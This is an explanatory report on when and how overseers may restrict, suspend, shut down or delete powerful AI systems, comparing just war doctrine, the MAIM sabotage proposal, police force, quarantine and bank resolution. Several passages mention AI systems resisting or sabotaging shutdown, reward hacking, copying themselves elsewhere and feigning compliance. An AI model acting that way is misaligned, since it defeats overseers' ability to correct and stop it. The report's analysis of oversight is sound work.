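# When an overseer may take control of or shut down a powerful AI system, and by what steps

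## What taking control of an AI system involves and who must justify it

An intervention in an AI system is any measure that someone with power over the system imposes to change or stop what it is doing. It can be as slight as limiting how fast the system answers or as drastic as deleting the model. An overseer is whoever holds that power, whether the company that developed the system, a firm that operates it, a regulator, a court or a state. Overseers intervene when customers misuse a system, when it is defective, and when they face a loss of control, meaning that the system does something its developer or operator did not intend and cannot readily correct.

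Lawmakers began to write rules for stopping AI systems as those systems moved from writing text to acting through other software, where they can spend money, change records and run code. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or a similar procedure. A South Korean statute provides for emergency shutdown, and in July 2026 two members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Congress had not enacted by October. But the legal scholar Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contained a binding requirement to stop anything. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complains that lawmakers who want kill switches have left it unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and what would justify using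 them.

### The parts of a system and the measures against them

People use "the AI" loosely to refer to several things. Training a model produces its weights, a very large file of numbers. The file does nothing until servers load it and run copies of the model, which engineers call inference. Any number of copies can run from one file. Customers reach those copies through accounts, apps and programming interfaces. An agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, also includes a conventional program that passes the model's output to tools such as a mail account or a browser. When a model "sends an email", it only outputs a request, which this program must then carry out. Perez concludes that text in which a model resists its own shutdown accomplishes nothing by itself, so an overseer can defeat the resistance by revoking the program's passwords or cutting its connections.

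Different parties control these parts, and a stop at any one of them leaves something untouched.

| What the overseer acts on | Who usually controls it | What a stop there can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer | Copies in other hands |
| Running copies | The firm that provides the model | Instructions the model has already issued |
| User access | The provider or operator | Copies that run inside the company |
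| An agent's tools and its program's server | The operator or a cloud firm | The program may try another tool or start again elsewhere |
| Processors and electric power | Chip makers, data centres, utilities | Effects already produced in other systems |
| The company | Its owners, the courts, the state | Copies and services outside the company |

The right-hand column matters most once a system has been active for a while. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it is part of, since other people and systems may already have acted on what the component produced. Stopping an agent also does not undo the payments and messages it has already sent.

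An overseer's main options are to restrict, suspend, shut down, delete or seize a system. A restricted system keeps running with limits, such as fewer users, a slower rate or one capability turned off. Suspension halts the system temporarily, with the intention of restarting it. A shutdown ends its operation without any planned return, although the weights survive and someone could start it again. Deletion destroys the weights, and nobody can reverse it unless a copy exists elsewhere. Seizure changes who is in charge of the system but need not change what it does. For example, a court-appointed manager might take over a company's servers and keep every service running. The House bill lists stopping inference, cutting off users, suspending particular accounts and shutting down. It includes no power to seize or delete a system, and it requires a company under an order to preserve the weights.

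Shutting down an AI system is different from deleting it, though public debate often calls both a "kill switch". In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) use "off-switch" for a mechanism that suspends a system and stores its weights and current state, and "kill-switch" for one that destroys it. The distinction matters even to someone who disregards the system's interests. An overseer who suspends a model by mistake can restore it and still examine the evidence of what went wrong, but may be able to do neither after deleting it.

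### Three relationships between overseer and system

The party able to stop an AI system is often not the one with the right to stop it. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) call whoever has technical control over a given switch the "intervention owner", and note that this party may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. A cloud firm can cut off an agent it knows nothing about, while the agency that knows about the danger may have no means of stopping it.

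How often each element is missing depends on the kind of system. Perez had two language models code reports from a public database of AI incidents and kept 1,213 for analysis. In 972 of them, nobody stopped the system. He judged that a stop had been possible but absent in 632 of those, and that the missing element was legal authority in 506 cases and technology in 126. These cases were largely deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, and his coding rules counted harmful content spread through platforms as a legal gap. Among agentic systems, technical gaps outnumbered legal ones 30 to 5. The agentic sample is small and mostly vehicles and robots, but it is closer to the systems this report covers. It suggests that giving overseers legal authority will achieve little where nobody has built the technical means to stop a system.

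Suppose that both exist. What the overseer then has to justify depends on its relationship to the system.

A developer needs no public authority to stop its own model, because it owns the weights and runs or rents the servers. In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back part of one model's training after finding reward hacking, in which a model earns its training score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The rollback interrupted no customers. Once customers rely on a model, the developer owes them what its contracts promise and, morally at least, some care in how it withdraws the service. A developer's judgment deserves suspicion mostly when it decides to keep a model running, because a company that earns money from the model has a reason not to stop it.

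A government that orders a firm to shut down a model is coercing a party with legal rights, so it must cite a law that grants the power, show that the facts meet that law's conditions, and give the firm a way to contest the order. American officials had no power designed for this purpose in June 2026, when they used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority plausible and the facts murky, while an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog expressed doubt that export rules cover access to a model at all. Anthropic would have faced no such dispute if it had withdrawn the models on its own initiative.

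A state that disables a system in another country cannot rely on a domestic statute, since its laws give it no authority over people and property there. The House bill would let officials investigate abroad, but it would shut systems down by ordering companies to act, and such orders achieve little against a company beyond the reach of American courts. If the state acts directly, by sabotage or by force, international law applies. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation, and governments disagree about when a cyber operation amounts to force. The acting state would also harm people who have no vote over its decisions and usually no access to its courts. It therefore needs a stronger justification than the developer or the domestic regulator, but it will often have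 worse evidence because it cannot inspect the system.

Defending one's own machines is easier to justify. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, removed intruding OpenAI agents from its systems without knowing whose they were, and it hardly needed to know. But that permission covers only its own network. Breaking into the machines the agents came from would have required a much stronger justification.

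### Why switching off a machine needs a reason

A laboratory need not justify switching off a model that nobody outside it uses, because the model is its property and owners can switch off their property without explaining themselves. This argument weakens as other people acquire a stake in the system.

Users and the services that depend on the system have the most obvious stake. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a research institute, complained that the June order came without warning or a transition period and hurt the cyber defenders who were using the models. A shutdown could also cause physical harm. Perez draws a comparison with industrial plants, where an abrupt halt can release heat, pressure or gas that the running process was containing. Lawmakers have begun to allow for this. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to consider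 whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The House bill would require officials to weigh the same risk and to consider moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. No user is entitled to keep a dangerous system running, but a hospital with no substitute has a strong claim to notice and a handover. That claim is much weaker for someone who can switch to a rival model the same afternoon.

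Anyone other than the developer who orders a takeover or shutdown must also justify it against the developer's legal rights, which include property in the weights and hardware, contracts with customers, and a fair chance to answer the case. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig blowout of 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal court blocked the order because officials had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government promptly replaced the order with another to the same effect, so the ruling helped the drillers less than it first seemed to. The court's objection still applies to AI, because evidence that one model is dangerous does not by itself show that competing models are.

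Officials might also abuse the power. *The Fable Fiasco*, a critique from the think tank R Street, asks whether the US government now has a kill switch for American laboratories whenever a vulnerability surfaces, no matter who claims to have found it. All software has vulnerabilities, so a power that any vulnerability can trigger would in effect let the government stop any company at will, including one that has displeased it. This is a better reason to limit the power than to reject it entirely. Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the question, accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

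The system's own interests are the most disputable source of the burden of justification, since nobody has established that any AI system has interests that count morally. Alexander and Simon do not think that today's language models qualify as persons, and they argue that a mandatory off-switch could be lawful even for a future system with a right to continued existence. They think such a right would mainly be a reason against deleting the system.

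An overseer may also have to justify leaving a system alone. Alexander and Simon point out that human-rights treaties protect life and security of person, and that a state may in some cases breach its obligations by failing to protect people from being killed by others. An official who could have stopped a lethal system and did nothing has made a decision that harmed people, and the absence of an order does not excuse it.

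### Whether to intervene, and how far

Whether there are grounds to intervene is a separate question from how far the intervention may go. People who dispute a particular shutdown often argue past each other because one side defends the grounds while the other attacks the extent. Both can be right. If a handful of accounts pose a real danger, for example, an overseer has good reason to block those accounts but not to cut off everyone else.

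Recent proposals separate the grounds for intervening from the extent of the intervention. Under the House bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred, for instance that a system has sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut it down. The order must then be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. California officials proposed a different threshold in November 2026, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency. Their plan, a recommendation without legal force, would let the state act before any harm occurs if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, but only with the least restrictive measure sufficient to remove the threat.

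Six conditions recur in answers to the two questions, and an escalator illustrates each one. Early one morning in February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and the moving steps caught his shirt and pulled it tight around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before an employee pressed the stop button, and he died ten days later.

Cause means a wrong or danger serious enough to justify coercion at all, such as a man choking, but not a rider's irritation at the noise. Authority means the person who acts has the right to do so. Everyone present at an escalator has that right, although London's railway byelaws, for example, punish anyone who uses an emergency control without reasonable cause. Imminence means the harm is about to happen or has already begun, as it had for the man in the station. A worn step that may fail next month calls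 for a scheduled repair instead.

Necessity means that no less harmful measure would give the same protection. Two riders had briefly pulled at the man without freeing him, so the button was the next thing to try. Proportionality means that the harm the measure does is not excessive compared with the harm it prevents. A sudden stop can throw other riders off their feet, but that harm is small compared with the loss of a life. Prospect of success means that the measure has a reasonable chance of working, as the button on that escalator did, unlike the button on the one beside it.

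Cause, authority and imminence bear mainly on whether to intervene, while necessity and proportionality bear mainly on how far to go. Prospect of success bears on both, because a measure that cannot work is unjustified however mild or forceful it is. The escalator is an easy case because one bystander can see the danger, has the right to act and is standing next to the stop button. With an agentic AI system, as Perez describes it, the party best placed to recognise the danger may have neither the right nor the means to stop the system, and the system itself may act to prevent being stopped.

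## Doctrines of war and self-defence, and where they fail to fit AI

Most of the conditions that the escalator example illustrated come from just war theory, which covers when a state may morally go to war and how it may fight. Just war theorists asked when one party may use force on another without first getting a court's permission, and an overseer faces much the same question. But they had armies and governments in mind, and some of their conditions depend on facts about these that do not hold for AI systems.

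### The conditions for going to war

Theorists disagree about the exact list. These six conditions are the usual ones, and each carries an assumption about the opponent.

| Condition | What it requires | What it assumes about the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Just cause | A wrong grave enough to answer with force, typically an armed attack | It is responsible for a wrong |
| Legitimate authority | A decision by a body entitled to make it | No shared court or police force can deal with it |
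| Right intention | An aim of ending the wrong and restoring peace, rather than gain | A later peace with it is possible |
| Last resort | No peaceful alternative that would work | It can respond to warnings, bargaining or pressure |
| Proportionality | Harm that is not excessive beside the good achieved | Much of the harm to it is permanent |
| Prospect of success | A reasonable chance of achieving the aim | It has limited forces and leaders who can concede |

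Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the best-known modern treatment, presents war as a relation between political communities, in which one state's aggression gives another a just cause for war. Jeff McMahan's *Killing in War* (2009) starts from individuals. McMahan asks whether each person is liable to defensive harm, meaning that they have lost, through their own conduct, the right not to be harmed in defence of others. Neither starting point fits AI well, because an AI system is not a political community and nobody has shown that it is a responsible individual.

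Lango (2014), in *The Ethics of Armed Conflict*, keeps only just cause, last resort, proportionality and the protection of noncombatants as core principles, and gives authority, intention and prospect of success a lesser role. He also requires whoever proposes to use force to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the conditions hold. This burden of proof can apply to AI unchanged, because it concerns the party using force and assumes nothing about the target.

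### Liability without a responsible agent

McMahan argues that people become liable to defensive harm by being morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm. He denies that a falling boulder or a charging tiger can violate anyone's rights, since neither can have a moral duty. Today's AI systems probably cannot have moral duties either. They can pursue a goal through many steps, but nobody has established that they understand moral reasons.

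Philosophers have long argued about the closest human case, the innocent threat. In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined that you are at the bottom of a well and someone throws a man down it, who will crush you unless you vaporise him with a ray gun. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1991 that you may kill him, although he has done nothing wrong, because he will otherwise violate your right not to be killed. Michael Otsuka replied in 1994 that you may not, because the man is no more responsible for the danger than a bystander, and you may not kill a bystander to save yourself.

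Neither answer creates much difficulty for switching off an AI system. If the system is not a moral patient, a being whose interests count for their own sake, it had no right in the first place, so the overseer need not prove that it lost one. If it is a moral patient, it resembles the falling man, and Otsuka's view would count against destroying it. But Otsuka was writing about killing, so his argument has much less force against a suspension that preserves the weights.

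Liability still matters for the people around the system. McMahan discusses a careful driver whose well-maintained car veers towards a pedestrian through a freak accident. He thinks the driver is liable to defensive force because she chose an activity she knew carried a small risk to others. Many philosophers find this too harsh when the force would kill her. It is easier to accept when the force would interrupt a business, as it usually would for a careful AI developer. The developer chose to run a powerful system for its own benefit, so it has a weak complaint if someone cuts off its servers to stop an attack, even if it followed every safety rule. Most of its customers imposed no risk on anyone, so the overseer must count their losses in full.

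A developer whose negligence made its model dangerous still has the right to stop it, even though a person who starts a fight usually cannot plead self-defence when the other side hits back. The difference is that the developer is mostly protecting third parties. If a man leaves his dog unchained and it attacks a child, his negligence gives him more reason to pull it off. Because the developer was at fault, it should compensate customers who lose service, and it may owe something to the system as well if the system has interests.

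### Many copies, no surrender and a stop that overseers can reverse

McMahan judges each soldier's liability separately, but thousands of copies of one model can run at the same time, and copies with the same weights will probably behave alike in similar circumstances. If one copy breaks into a bank's network, it would be foolish to leave the others alone, as a liability test would require. A product recall is a better comparison, because a manufacturer withdraws every car with the faulty brake without claiming that each one has crashed. The right scope depends on what went wrong, since a fault in the weights makes every copy suspect, while a malicious customer's instructions cast doubt only on the copies that received them.

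The laws of war also forbid attacks on a soldier who has clearly surrendered, and a government can end the fighting by ordering its army to stop. An AI system has no recognised way to do either. It can output a promise to stop, but the promise does not bind other copies, and an overseer cannot reliably tell from the text what the system will do next. The rule that a defender must stop using force once the threat is over still applies. An overseer can confirm that the threat is over by checking that it has revoked the agent's passwords, that no copies are running and that the weights are in safe custody. This resembles capture more than surrender because it does not require the system's cooperation.

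An overseer can undo a suspension, unlike the deaths in a war, and this is the biggest difference between the two. It is a good reason to accept weaker grounds for a suspension than for a war. But proportionality still applies, because a restart does not make up for what users lost during the outage. The harm to weigh is mostly harm to other people.

The success of a shutdown is harder to define when copies of the system may survive elsewhere. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, notes that even ordinary wars have no universal scale of success. For Ukraine, success could mean recovering Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022 or surviving as an independent state. He also cites the 2011 intervention in Libya, where NATO's military victory was never in doubt but the country then disintegrated politically. An overseer could make a similar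 mistake by destroying a data centre while copies of the model remain in other hands, so it should decide beforehand what it is trying to achieve. A stop that cannot reach every copy may still be worthwhile if it gives banks and hospitals a week to repair their software.

### The *Caroline* and the requirement of imminence

On the night of 29 December 1837, a British force crossed the Niagara River from Canada into New York State and boarded the *Caroline*, an American steamer that had been supplying rebels on a Canadian island. The raiders set the ship on fire and sent it towards the falls, and at least one man died. Britain claimed self-defence. Forcese recounts in *Impasse* that the British envoy called the ship's conduct piratical, and that Britain accused American authorities of being unwilling or unable to stop the attacks on Canada.

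Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, answered in a note of 24 April 1841 that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was instant and overwhelming, "leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He also demanded proof that a warning would have been useless, that the raiders could not have waited for daylight and that seizing and holding the ship would not have been enough. Lawyers still treat Webster's test as the classic statement of imminence, although the raid itself may have failed it. *The Merits of the Case*, a study of whether the raid was lawful, cites a historian who thought it hardly met Webster's requirements. The English lawyer Robert Phillimore, writing in 1842, thought the raid was self-defence.

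Pre-emptive force is used against an attack that is about to begin, and preventive force is used against a danger expected later. Walzer's test for pre-emption is less strict than Webster's. He thinks a state may strike first if its enemy has shown an intention to injure it, is actively preparing to do so, and would pose a much greater risk if the state waited. He considers Israel's 1967 strike on Egypt to have met this test. He rejects wars fought merely to stop a rival from growing too strong.

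Supporters of preventive war reply that a danger is easiest to stop early. The Bush administration argued in 2002 that states could not wait for visible preparations when an enemy could hide its weapons. It invaded Iraq the following year, citing weapons stockpiles that did not exist. The earlier a state acts, the more it relies on a forecast, and the people who make the forecast are often afraid or have something to gain.

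Imminence is the hardest condition to apply to AI. An army has to assemble before it invades, but a system that has found a way to copy itself out of a company's network might give no warning that people could recognise in time. The best defence of requiring imminence is that it was always a substitute for necessity. Waiting is usually right because the evidence improves and other options may appear, but that reason no longer applies once waiting would lose the last chance to act effectively. The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts took this view of cyberattacks. They would let a state act in its last window of opportunity, provided that the attacker was clearly committed to attacking. Such commitment is harder to establish for an AI system, because the ability to escape or attack does not show that it will.

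Webster's test is much too strict for a domestic overseer. A developer that pauses its model for a day on a reasonable suspicion doesn't cross a border or kill anyone, so it can act long before the danger is instant and overwhelming. His demand for proof that seizing the ship would not have been enough is more useful. Similarly, an overseer who wants to delete a model should have to show why holding its weights would not be enough.

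### Intervening to protect people in another country

A doctrine separate from self-defence covers intervention on behalf of people whose own government is killing them or failing to protect them. Its main text is the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty's *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), written after the world had failed to stop massacres in Rwanda and Bosnia. The commission would allow military intervention only against large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing that is happening or imminently likely. It also requires right intention, last resort, proportional means and a reasonable prospect of success, and it asks intervening states to seek the UN Security Council's approval first.

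This fits AI better than self-defence does in one respect. The commission's threshold includes deaths that result from a state's neglect or inability to act, so an intervening state would not have to identify an attacker who planned the harm. A government that let a company keep running a system nobody could control might meet the threshold if mass deaths were imminent. Most AI incidents would fall far short of it. The commission also excluded attacks on the intervening state's own nationals from its framework, because the UN Charter gives clearer authority for self-defence. A system that endangered every country would raise claims under both the commission's framework and self-defence.

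The doctrine would probably fail on the question of who may authorise force. The commission asked the Security Council's five permanent members not to veto a rescue where their vital interests were not at stake. The United States and China are permanent members and would surely regard their leading AI projects as vital interests, so the request would not restrain them in the cases that matter most. The commission warned that states might act without the Council if it failed to respond to a grave enough emergency, but governments never accepted that as permission. The encyclopedia article *Responsibility to protect* notes that the Council is still the only body that can authorise force under the doctrine.

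Right intention is also doubtful when the intervening state is a competitor, because it would gain from disabling the leading AI project whether or not the danger was real. The commission expected mixed motives and required only that protection be the primary purpose. A practical check for AI is whether the state has stopped equivalent work of its own, because a government that sabotages a rival's training run while continuing the same kind of run at home is not protecting anyone from that kind of system.

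### Force short of war

An intervention against a foreign AI project would more likely be a cyber operation or a single missile strike than an invasion. Philosophers have developed a theory of limited force for such acts, called *jus ad vim*. As Renic describes it, the theory covers measures such as temporary no-fly zones, drone strikes and commando raids, and it adds a condition about the probability of escalation. Daniel Brunstetter, who wrote a 2021 book on limited force, argues for a presumption against escalation because the consequences of a wider war are hard to predict. A strike that is likely to start a war therefore fails the test even if it does little damage itself. Lango instead applies the ordinary just war principles to small operations, such as intercepting a secret shipment of nuclear weapons.

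To judge the risk of escalation, a government must estimate how its opponent will react. With AI there may be two opponents. The state that hosts the data centre may retaliate, and the AI system, if it is running and able to act, may respond to a partial shutdown by copying itself elsewhere. Governments have centuries of experience with how other governments react, but almost none with how such systems do.

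Renic doubts that predictive software would solve the problem even for ordinary wars, since nobody can quantify will, morale or luck. The victim of a covert operation may not know whom to blame, which may make such operations look safer. Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges before researchers discovered it in 2010, did not start a war. But Iran was far weaker than the states it suspected, so its reaction is not a reliable guide to how China or the United States would react.

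### Deterrence by mutual sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rival states will deter one another from reckless AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, and they propose basing relations between the leading AI powers on this threat. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone possessed it might develop weapons that no rival could resist, and might even escape nuclear retaliation. If the state lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Either outcome would threaten its rivals' survival, so they would try to disable the project before it was finished. They would have a fair chance of succeeding, because the largest data centres are too big and hot to hide easily underground. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to start such a project.

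"Superintelligence Strategy" calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War. The paper also describes an escalation ladder, measures arranged from mild to severe. The ladder starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, for instance by an insider who tampers with training data or by hackers who degrade a model while it trains. Next come open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. To reduce the danger, the paper recommends that governments make the ladder clear in advance, build data centres away from cities and agree to inspections.

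Critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that MAD had a clear red line, a nuclear attack, while MAIM has nothing comparable. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, reaches a similar conclusion by checking the proposal against the usual conditions for deterrence, such as a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

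The proposal also faces the moral objection that it licenses preventive war. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Mazarr fears that each side would watch the other's research with near-paranoid attention and stand ready to start a war over ambiguous signs. Under MAD, he points out, neither side gained by going first because each could survive a first strike and retaliate, whereas MAIM depends on going first. The paper proposing MAIM calls the sabotage preventive, while *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the same three men, calls it pre-emptive.

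In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer that the bid for dominance is the real aggression and could count as an act of war, so sabotage would be self-defence. They also argue that a race to superintelligence would tempt states to attack one another whether or not anyone endorsed MAIM, and that an agreed escalation ladder would give them milder options than war. They suggest an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously, as a red line. David Abecassis, another critic, objected that a recursion might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years according to most projections.

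That reply weakens their claim of self-defence. If a recursion takes months or years, a rival has time to deliberate, so sabotage at the outset is preventive by Webster's standard. It is also preventive by Walzer's standard, unless the state running the recursion has shown that it intends to injure others. If a recursion takes days, the danger may be imminent, but a rival would struggle to confirm it in time. Hendrycks and Khoja could use the last-window argument that a finished superintelligence might make any later defence impossible. This argument is serious, but it still requires good evidence that the project is close to success, and a reason to treat building a dominant technology as a commitment to use it against others. Hendrycks and Khoja also describe the threat of sabotage as an effort to maintain "some balance of power", which is the kind of reason for war that Walzer rejects.

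A better argument for sabotaging a rival's AI project is that the rival could lose control of it. This argument does not depend on the rival's intentions, and sabotage would protect the rival's own citizens along with everyone else. But the same argument applies to an uncontrollable project run by an ally or by the state considering sabotage.

The more severe a government's action against another's AI project, the more it should have to prove. Governments already spy on one another, and espionage may supply the evidence needed to decide on anything harsher. Quietly spoiling a training run wastes money and time but probably kills nobody, so it could be justified against an uncontrolled recursion if the other government had ignored warnings and refused inspections. A missile strike on a data centre could kill its staff and start a war between nuclear powers, so it should have to meet something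 close to Webster's test.

Whether the use of force is a last resort depends partly on what else could reduce the danger. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes while they strengthen their own infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also aims to deter conflict through resilience. Neither plan would stop a rival that was about to lose control of its system, but both would make waiting less dangerous. A state that has neglected such precautions is in a poor position to claim that it had no choice of means.

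## Police force, quarantine, bank resolution and emergency stops as models

Most interventions in AI systems will happen inside one country, where officials have standing powers to coerce people and companies. A police officer, health department or bank regulator acts under rules that lawmakers or courts set in advance, and usually has to answer for the decision afterwards. These rules are closer than the laws of war to what an AI overseer needs, but each depends on facts about its usual target.

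### Police force and the use-of-force continuum

In 1984 Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, felt an insulin reaction coming on and asked a friend to drive him to a shop for orange juice. He saw a long queue, hurried out and got back into the car. A police officer named Connor found this suspicious and stopped the car. Officers handcuffed Graham and injured him, then let him go when they learned nothing had happened in the shop.

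In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held that courts must judge the force police use in an arrest or stop by its "objective reasonableness", so Graham, who was suing the officers, did not have to prove that they meant to hurt him. Courts consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat, and whether he was resisting or fleeing. FLETC's *The “No 20/20 Hindsight” Rule*, from the US government's police training centres, says this list is incomplete, and FLETC's *The Objective Test* warns against considering any factor alone. Although courts review the force afterward, they must judge it from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene and allow for split-second decisions. A model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also lists how much time the officer had and whether the officer tried to limit the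 force.

The ruling sets an outer limit on force but does not arrange it in steps. Many police departments added steps of their own, called a use-of-force continuum. A typical version matches each level of force to a level of resistance. It starts with the officer's presence and rises through spoken orders, physical holds and less-lethal weapons such as pepper spray to lethal force.

Some agencies later abandoned rigid continua because real encounters do not escalate in order. A suspect may draw a gun at once, and an officer who thinks every lower step must come first could hesitate and die. Conversely, an officer whose order has failed may automatically move up a level when stepping back and waiting would work better. Lawyers could also present a skipped step as misconduct even when the force was lawful. In 2016 the Police Executive Research Forum, an American association of police leaders,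 recommended a decision cycle in which officers keep reassessing the situation. The continuum was clear, however, and a standard of "reasonable" force gives a new recruit much less guidance.

An engineer who cuts off an AI agent during a break-in deserves the same allowance for haste as a police officer, but the engineer's employer does not if it had months to write a procedure and neglected to. The police model also depends on resistance being visible. An officer can usually see when a suspect has stopped struggling, whereas an AI system can appear to comply in one place while a copy keeps running elsewhere. Overseers can also mistake harmless behavior for misconduct, as the police did when they injured Graham. An agent that suddenly copies a large file may only be making a backup.

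### Quarantine and civil commitment

Health officials may confine people who might carry an infectious disease, even if they have done nothing wrong. Quarantine doesn't require anyone to show that its target is responsible for the danger, so it avoids the problem that liability to defensive harm raised for AI.

The usual standards for such measures come from the United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation of Provisions* (1984). Friedman and Gostin (2023), in *Human Rights Principles in Public Health Emergencies*, call them the chief international instrument in the field, though Gostin helped to draft them. They interpret a human-rights treaty but are not themselves a treaty. Temple Law School's *United Nation Cybercrime Treaty Negotiations* attributes them to a group of legal experts.

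Under the principles, a state may restrict rights on health grounds if it faces a serious threat to the population or to individuals. It must act under a law already in force, aim the measure specifically at preventing disease or injury or at caring for the sick, and use no more restrictive means than it needs. The state bears the burden of justifying the restriction, and anyone affected must be able to challenge abuse. *Emergency Measures and COVID-19* (2020), guidance from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), specifies that the state must choose the least intrusive option among those that might achieve the result, so it need not try a mild measure that would obviously fail.

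A stricter test applies when a state suspends rights in a national emergency. Each measure must respond to an actual, clear, present or imminent danger, and an "apprehension of potential danger" is not enough. Ordinary quarantine does not have to meet that test, so officials can quarantine someone who has been exposed but shows no symptoms.

Health officials typically begin with monitoring, then confine a person at home, and then in a guarded facility. In 2014 the nurse Kaci Hickox returned to the United States after treating Ebola patients in Sierra Leone. New Jersey held her in a tent for several days, and Maine then asked a court to keep her away from other people. The judge refused because she had no symptoms and the state had not shown that confinement was necessary. He ordered her to accept daily monitoring and coordinate her travel with health officials. Courts do not always restrain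 officials this well. After COVID-19, the International Commission of Jurists' *Principles and Guidelines on Human Rights and Public Health Emergencies* (2024) concluded that nearly every country had too often neglected or violated human rights.

Civil commitment, which confines people with a mental illness who may be dangerous, depends even more on prediction. Texas had committed Frank Addington to mental hospitals ten times by 1975, when police arrested him for threatening his mother. He admitted that he was ill but denied that he was probably dangerous, and argued that the state should have to prove its case for committing him beyond reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial. The Texas Supreme Court required the state to show only that its case was more likely true than not.

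In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court chose a standard between the ordinary civil and criminal ones, clear and convincing evidence. It thought the civil standard too weak because wrongful confinement harms a person far more than wrongful release harms the state, and because a jury might commit someone over a few isolated instances of odd behaviour, which everyone shows at some time. But psychiatrists can seldom be certain about future danger, so the criminal standard might have blocked commitments that patients badly needed. The court added that doctors and relatives would keep observing the patient and could correct a mistake. *Clear but Unconvincing*, a critique of the decision, argues that the loss of liberty is serious enough to require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and that the lower standard harms patients and public safety.

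Isolating a suspect model while investigators examine it resembles both practices. The court's warning about isolated oddities applies well here, because almost any language model occasionally produces strange text. The court also expected later review to correct mistakes, which can happen after a suspension but not after a deletion when no copy survives.

The comparison with quarantine is weakest on when to release the system. Ebola has an incubation period of at most 21 days, so a contact who is still healthy on day 22 can go free. AI systems have no such period. A model that behaves well for three weeks may be safe, or it may not have met the conditions under which it misbehaves. An AI quarantine therefore needs review dates and a list of tests that would end it, or it could continue indefinitely by default. Confining a model is also harder than confining a patient to one room, because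 officials would have to trace every running copy.

### Prompt corrective action for banks

Congress gave bank regulators an unusually precise set of steps in 1991, after regulators had let insolvent savings institutions stay open for years and increased the eventual cost to taxpayers. The law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, ties mandatory measures to a bank's capital, which is roughly the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or the insurance fund must.

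The thresholds below come from *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), a manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits. The first three ratios compare capital of increasing quality with the bank's assets weighted by risk, while the leverage ratio uses unweighted assets. A bank qualifies for either of the top two categories only if it passes every test in that category's row.

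| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 | Common equity tier 1 | Leverage | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | No payouts that would leave the bank undercapitalised |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits obtained through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% | No dividends, a recovery plan within 45 days, limits on growth and new business |
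| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Limits on executive pay, and at least one stronger step such as a forced share sale, a merger or the dismissal of managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | | | | A receiver or conservator within 90 days, unless the regulator documents a better course |

Regulators normally give a bank notice and at least 14 days to respond before they issue a directive. In an urgent case they can issue it first, and the bank then has 14 days to appeal. The FDIC has 60 days to consider the appeal, and the directive usually stays in force during that time. Regulators may also treat a bank with unsafe practices as if it were one category lower, but they cannot use this power to move it into the bottom category. They can take over a bank on separate grounds, such as when it hides its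 books or refuses to let examiners inspect them.

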